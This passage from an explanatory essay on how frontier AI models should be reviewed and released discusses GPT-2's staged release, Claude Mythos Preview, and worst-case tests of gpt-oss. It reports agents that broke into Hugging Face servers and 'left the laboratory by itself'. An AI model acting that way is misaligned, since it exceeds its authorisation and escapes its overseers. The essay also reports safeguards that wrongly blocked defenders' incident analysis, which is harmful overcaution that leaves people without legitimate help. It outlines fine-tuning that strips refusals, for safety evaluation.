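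Now suppose malicious developers account for 90 units of harm, and misuse and accidents for 5 each. Reviews then prevent only 2.5 units and add 9, so they increase total harm by 6.5 units and the strong conclusion is right.

If malicious developers account for M of the 100 units, the net gain is:

0.25 × (100 − M) − 0.1 × M = 25 − 0.35M

This is positive as long as M is less than about 71. The next table shows how this limit depends on how effective reviews are and how much damage the delay does. Each entry is the share of all harm that malicious developers would have to cause before reviews did more harm than good.

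| Cut in misuse and accidents | Delay raises malicious developers' harm by 2% | By 10% | By 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 33% | 17% |
| 25% | 93% | 71% | 50% |
| 50% | 96% | 83% | 67% |

A quick review can be worthwhile even if it prevents little, but a weak review that causes a long delay is hard to justify even if malicious developers are a fairly small part of the problem.

The figure for accidents may be too optimistic for the reviews that companies have mostly used, which test finished models. Such tests would not have stopped any of the breaches described above. If reviews had no effect on accidents but still cut misuse by a quarter, the net gain in the first example would fall from 18 units to 10.5. Any accidents that the tests themselves cause would reduce the gain further.

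However, a review that delays an open-weight model also delays the malicious developers who would alter it, while the calculation assumes that reviews can only help them. So the harm that counts against reviews comes mainly from malicious developers who don't depend on anyone else's next model, such as a state with its own chips and staff.

Nobody has measured these shares. In the public record, misuse and accidents are much more common than attacks with models that a malicious developer trained from scratch. The criminals Anthropic caught and the former Boko Haram members in the interviews used existing models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. But the record is biased, because a government that had trained a model for sabotage would keep it secret.

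Frequency is also a poor guide to expected harm if a few disasters could outweigh everything else. The AI-assisted terrorist plots mentioned earlier killed dozens of people in total. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, and there is no good way to tell whether the true chance is ten times higher or lower. The same uncertainty applies to an accident in which a company loses control of a model far more capable than those of 2026.

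Using the middle figures in the table, someone who opposes reviews because of malicious developers must believe that those developers will cause at least two and a half times as much harm as all misuse and accidents combined. Someone who expects a hostile state to build the most dangerous models might believe that, but the number of criminals with models stripped of their safeguards does not support it.

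## How should models be released if some developers ignore safety?

After a review, a company can release a model to everyone, give it to selected users first, or hold it back. The argument about malicious developers seems to count against holding it back. If someone else will soon publish a comparable model without safeguards, criminals can use that one instead, and the careful company will have given up sales without preventing the misuse.

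The benefit of withholding a model depends heavily on how soon a developer that ignores safety will release a comparable one. If a comparable model is already available, withholding prevents very little misuse. If it is four months away, attackers go without those abilities for four months, and defenders can use the time to prepare if they have useful work to do. Withholding a model may also delay the comparable one by slowing down imitators.

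### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, and published only a small version because it feared misuse. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI adopted *staged release*, its term for publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full size, in November.

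By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had published a full-size copy, and some other developers had begun staged releases of their own. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

That same month, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language models published a full-size copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that delaying a release only works if the model is hard to replicate, and that a great many people could have replicated GPT-2. They also thought large language models were the best tool for countering text written by such models, so publishing one would help defenders.

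When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without any release. Other developers had published larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Its research partners had found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish.

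The lack of misuse is not good evidence that staged release worked, because anyone who wanted to misuse a full-size model that autumn could have downloaded the students' copy. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not useful enough to criminals. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became more reliable and coherent.

GPT-2 is also a poor guide to models that cost far more to train. The chip time for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost roughly $60 million, about 1,200 times as much as the students' copy of GPT-2. Two students with a grant could not afford to copy a frontier model today, so a company that withholds one has to consider a few rich competitors who could build their own and thieves who could steal it.

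### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because, it said, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company also expected others to have similar models before long. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it gave the model to people who maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws first.

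Eleven launch partners got access, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In October it introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models, which security professionals can apply for.

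One of the flaws the model found was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

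Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May, 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses patched flaws faster, largely because they were changing their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

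Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws of all severities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
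| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check are probably false alarms, and Anthropic may not notice every patch. But a patch protects only the users who install it.

### What critics said about the project

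The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. His short post included no evidence about other models, and Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos was better, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this leaves outsiders unable to check many of the company's claims for months.

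*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a later audit based on Anthropic's own records, found that after nearly five months, less than 10 per cent of the project's 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he also calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding them. His figures suggest that the headline number of serious flaws is too high, and that defenders' greatest shortage is of people to check and fix flaws.

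Others disagreed about who should decide. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Hatheway accepted that Anthropic was trying to be responsible, but objected that the restriction left public safety to the discretion of a few executives.

Government decisions can be just as arbitrary. In June 2026, the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI reportedly limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. It predicted that without a standard, the government would always refuse.

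### How many days do defenders gain?

Suppose a company gives defenders a new model on day 0, and a comparable open-weight model appears on day 120, roughly the average lag Epoch AI measured. If the company keeps its own model restricted, defenders have up to 120 days before attackers can use a model that capable. If it releases the model publicly on day 30 and attackers get around the safeguards, defenders have 30 days.

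Defenders' head start begins when they get access to the model and ends when the model is released publicly, a comparable model appears, or the model is stolen, whichever comes first.

Defenders can't spend all of that time looking for flaws, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone patches it and users install the patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw that Mythos finds takes two weeks to patch on average. Security researchers then usually wait about 45 days before they publish the details, so that users have time to update. If each flaw takes 14 + 45 = 59 days, defenders must report it by day 61 for it to be patched, and for users to have had time to update, by day 120.

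| What happens | Head start | Last day to report a flaw and finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| Public release on day 0 | None | None |
| Public release on day 30 | 30 days | None |
| Restricted, but a thief takes the model on day 45 | 45 days | None |
| Public release on day 90 | 90 days | Day 31 |
| Restricted until a comparable model appears | 120 days | Day 61 |

A month's restriction may therefore achieve much less than a quarter of what four months would. It would still help somewhat, because maintainers could patch the flaws they heard about in the first 16 days, and careful users would install those patches quickly. But if a company delayed a public release for only a few weeks, most of the world's software probably wouldn't be safer by the end.

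The two-week average is probably too optimistic, because nobody yet knows how long the unpatched flaws will take to fix. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source projects and learned of about three patches a day. At that rate, another 120 days would bring roughly 390 patches, and the backlog is already over 4,400. Paying more people to check and fix flaws might therefore help more than a longer restriction.

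Attackers don't always need the newest model. The criminals and state hackers whom Anthropic caught did a lot of damage with older ones. The head start also only helps against dangers that defenders can prepare for. A software company can patch a flaw in four months, but a health service can't develop and stockpile a vaccine for every disease that someone might make.

### Why open-weight models need a different test

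When the US government wanted the public to stop using Fable, it could have the model switched off because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can switch off a model once people have downloaded its weights. Those people can also remove every safeguard, so reviewers have to assess what a malicious downstream developer could do with the model after altering it.

OpenAI considered this question before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that OpenAI examined: whether someone could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

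In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and over a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. This attacker is much more capable than the typical downstream developer.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and solve expert problems, such as finding errors they had planted in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

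| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Practical laboratory knowledge, errors in procedures, and planning of biological attacks | Competition puzzles and five simulated networks |
| Effect of the malicious training | Large gains on some tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no gain |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3, a closed model | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the others | Worse on the puzzles; neither model got through a network without hints |
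| Compared with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

SecureBio ran further biology tests and found that the altered model performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High", so it concluded that gpt-oss was too, and released it. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public.

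The researchers may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because they used a fairly small set of training problems and gave the model simple tools. They had also filtered dangerous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might get further by putting it back. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the added risk from this model, because the others didn't get the same malicious training and may be more dangerous than their scores suggest. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, although SecureBio and METR gave feedback on the work.

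A deeper problem with comparing a new model to those already public is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose an open-weight model becomes unacceptably dangerous at a score of 100, and the best one available scores 80. If each new release beats the last by three points, each step looks small, but the seventh release scores 101. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds. OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 had the same weakness, because OpenAI compared the full model with the version released three months earlier.

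Wallace and colleagues also expected that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have since become much better at hacking, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about newer models.

SaferAI, CAISI and other testers of later open-weight models have mostly measured how capable the published version was or how often it refused requests. Tech Against Terrorism also tested models without their safeguards, but it didn't train them to be better at terrorism. Z.ai used its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 partly to strengthen controls that a malicious developer could remove the day the weights came out.

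In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would test both open-weight and closed frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the tests to release a model in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that he didn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

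### The case for publishing weights

That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models strengthen defence because more people can find and fix flaws in them. They also said that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect and respond to the attacks. The students who copied GPT-2 had made much the same argument.

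Amodei disagreed a few days later. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones.

The best evidence for the companies' view came from the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to analyze how OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

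Safeguards that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker hinder defenders, as they did in this case during an emergency. A developer could reduce the problem by verifying customers in advance and relaxing the safeguards for security staff, as Anthropic does in its verification programme. But people don't always know beforehand that they will need access. A company that has an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to ask anyone for permission or send confidential records to an outside supplier in the middle of a crisis.

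This is a good argument for having capable open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable model immediately. Hugging Face managed with the open-weight models that already existed. A company could give a new model to defenders first and publish the weights only after important flaws had patches, or never publish them if an altered version could help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models would then stay some months behind the frontier, roughly where they are now. The risk is that defenders without special access, such as small firms, would face attackers who had stolen a better model or gained access to one by deception.

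### Making release depend on a safety case

Hassabis's plan would require tests before a release. A stricter proposal would make release depend on an audited *safety case*, which UK AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The company would have to show that its model is safe, so a reviewer wouldn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965.

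*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a model that is good at hacking, the objective might be that no customer can use it to shut down a hospital. The company could argue that its filters and monitoring would stop a customer who tried, and offer as evidence the results of tests in which experts attempted to get past them. The scope would be limited to vetted customers who use the model on the company's servers.

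The same safety case couldn't justify publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters. The company would have to argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that even an altered version wasn't capable enough to do severe harm. That argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

An opinion article in Observer favours this kind of check on releases because it doesn't restrict development. The article compares AI companies to drug companies, which can experiment freely in the laboratory but must show that a drug is safe before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a drug, an AI agent can leave the laboratory by itself, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

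Westover made a similar objection in November 2026, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Blocking releases doesn't stop state hackers from stealing research, which he thinks they could do because AI companies' security is poor. He compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. It could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, which would leave everyone less informed. And if a company only promises to stop later, its rivals have little reason to believe it.

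His other main objection is that nobody knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let the industry continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on much as before but with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also treat some companies more leniently than others.

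Supporters of safety cases could answer the point about theft by making security one of the objectives, so that a company would have to show that outsiders couldn't steal its model or the research behind it. The company would have to do this before training began, because the research is worth stealing long before a release. Amodei proposed something close to this the day Westover's article appeared. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and letting the government block unsafe models. Critics thought the proposals were too weak, and Rep. Greg Casar called for a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

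If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, a strict auditor would refuse it, and the rule would have worked. Westover doubts that auditors would be so strict. The government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 in June shows that officials can also be too strict, holding models back without saying what would satisfy them. Both mistakes are more likely when there is no agreed standard of evidence, so publishing one would help with either.

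In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says risk-based rules would be ideal if they were run well, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. But it worries that risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it. For now, Westover prefers fixed limits that require less judgement, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for that research. He also wants companies to become secure against attacks by states.

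Westover lists, as a lesser objection, the familiar concern that a safety case might delay a company so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has several months to spare. But the objection applies at least as much to his own six-month rule, which would delay the research use of safe models as well as dangerous ones.
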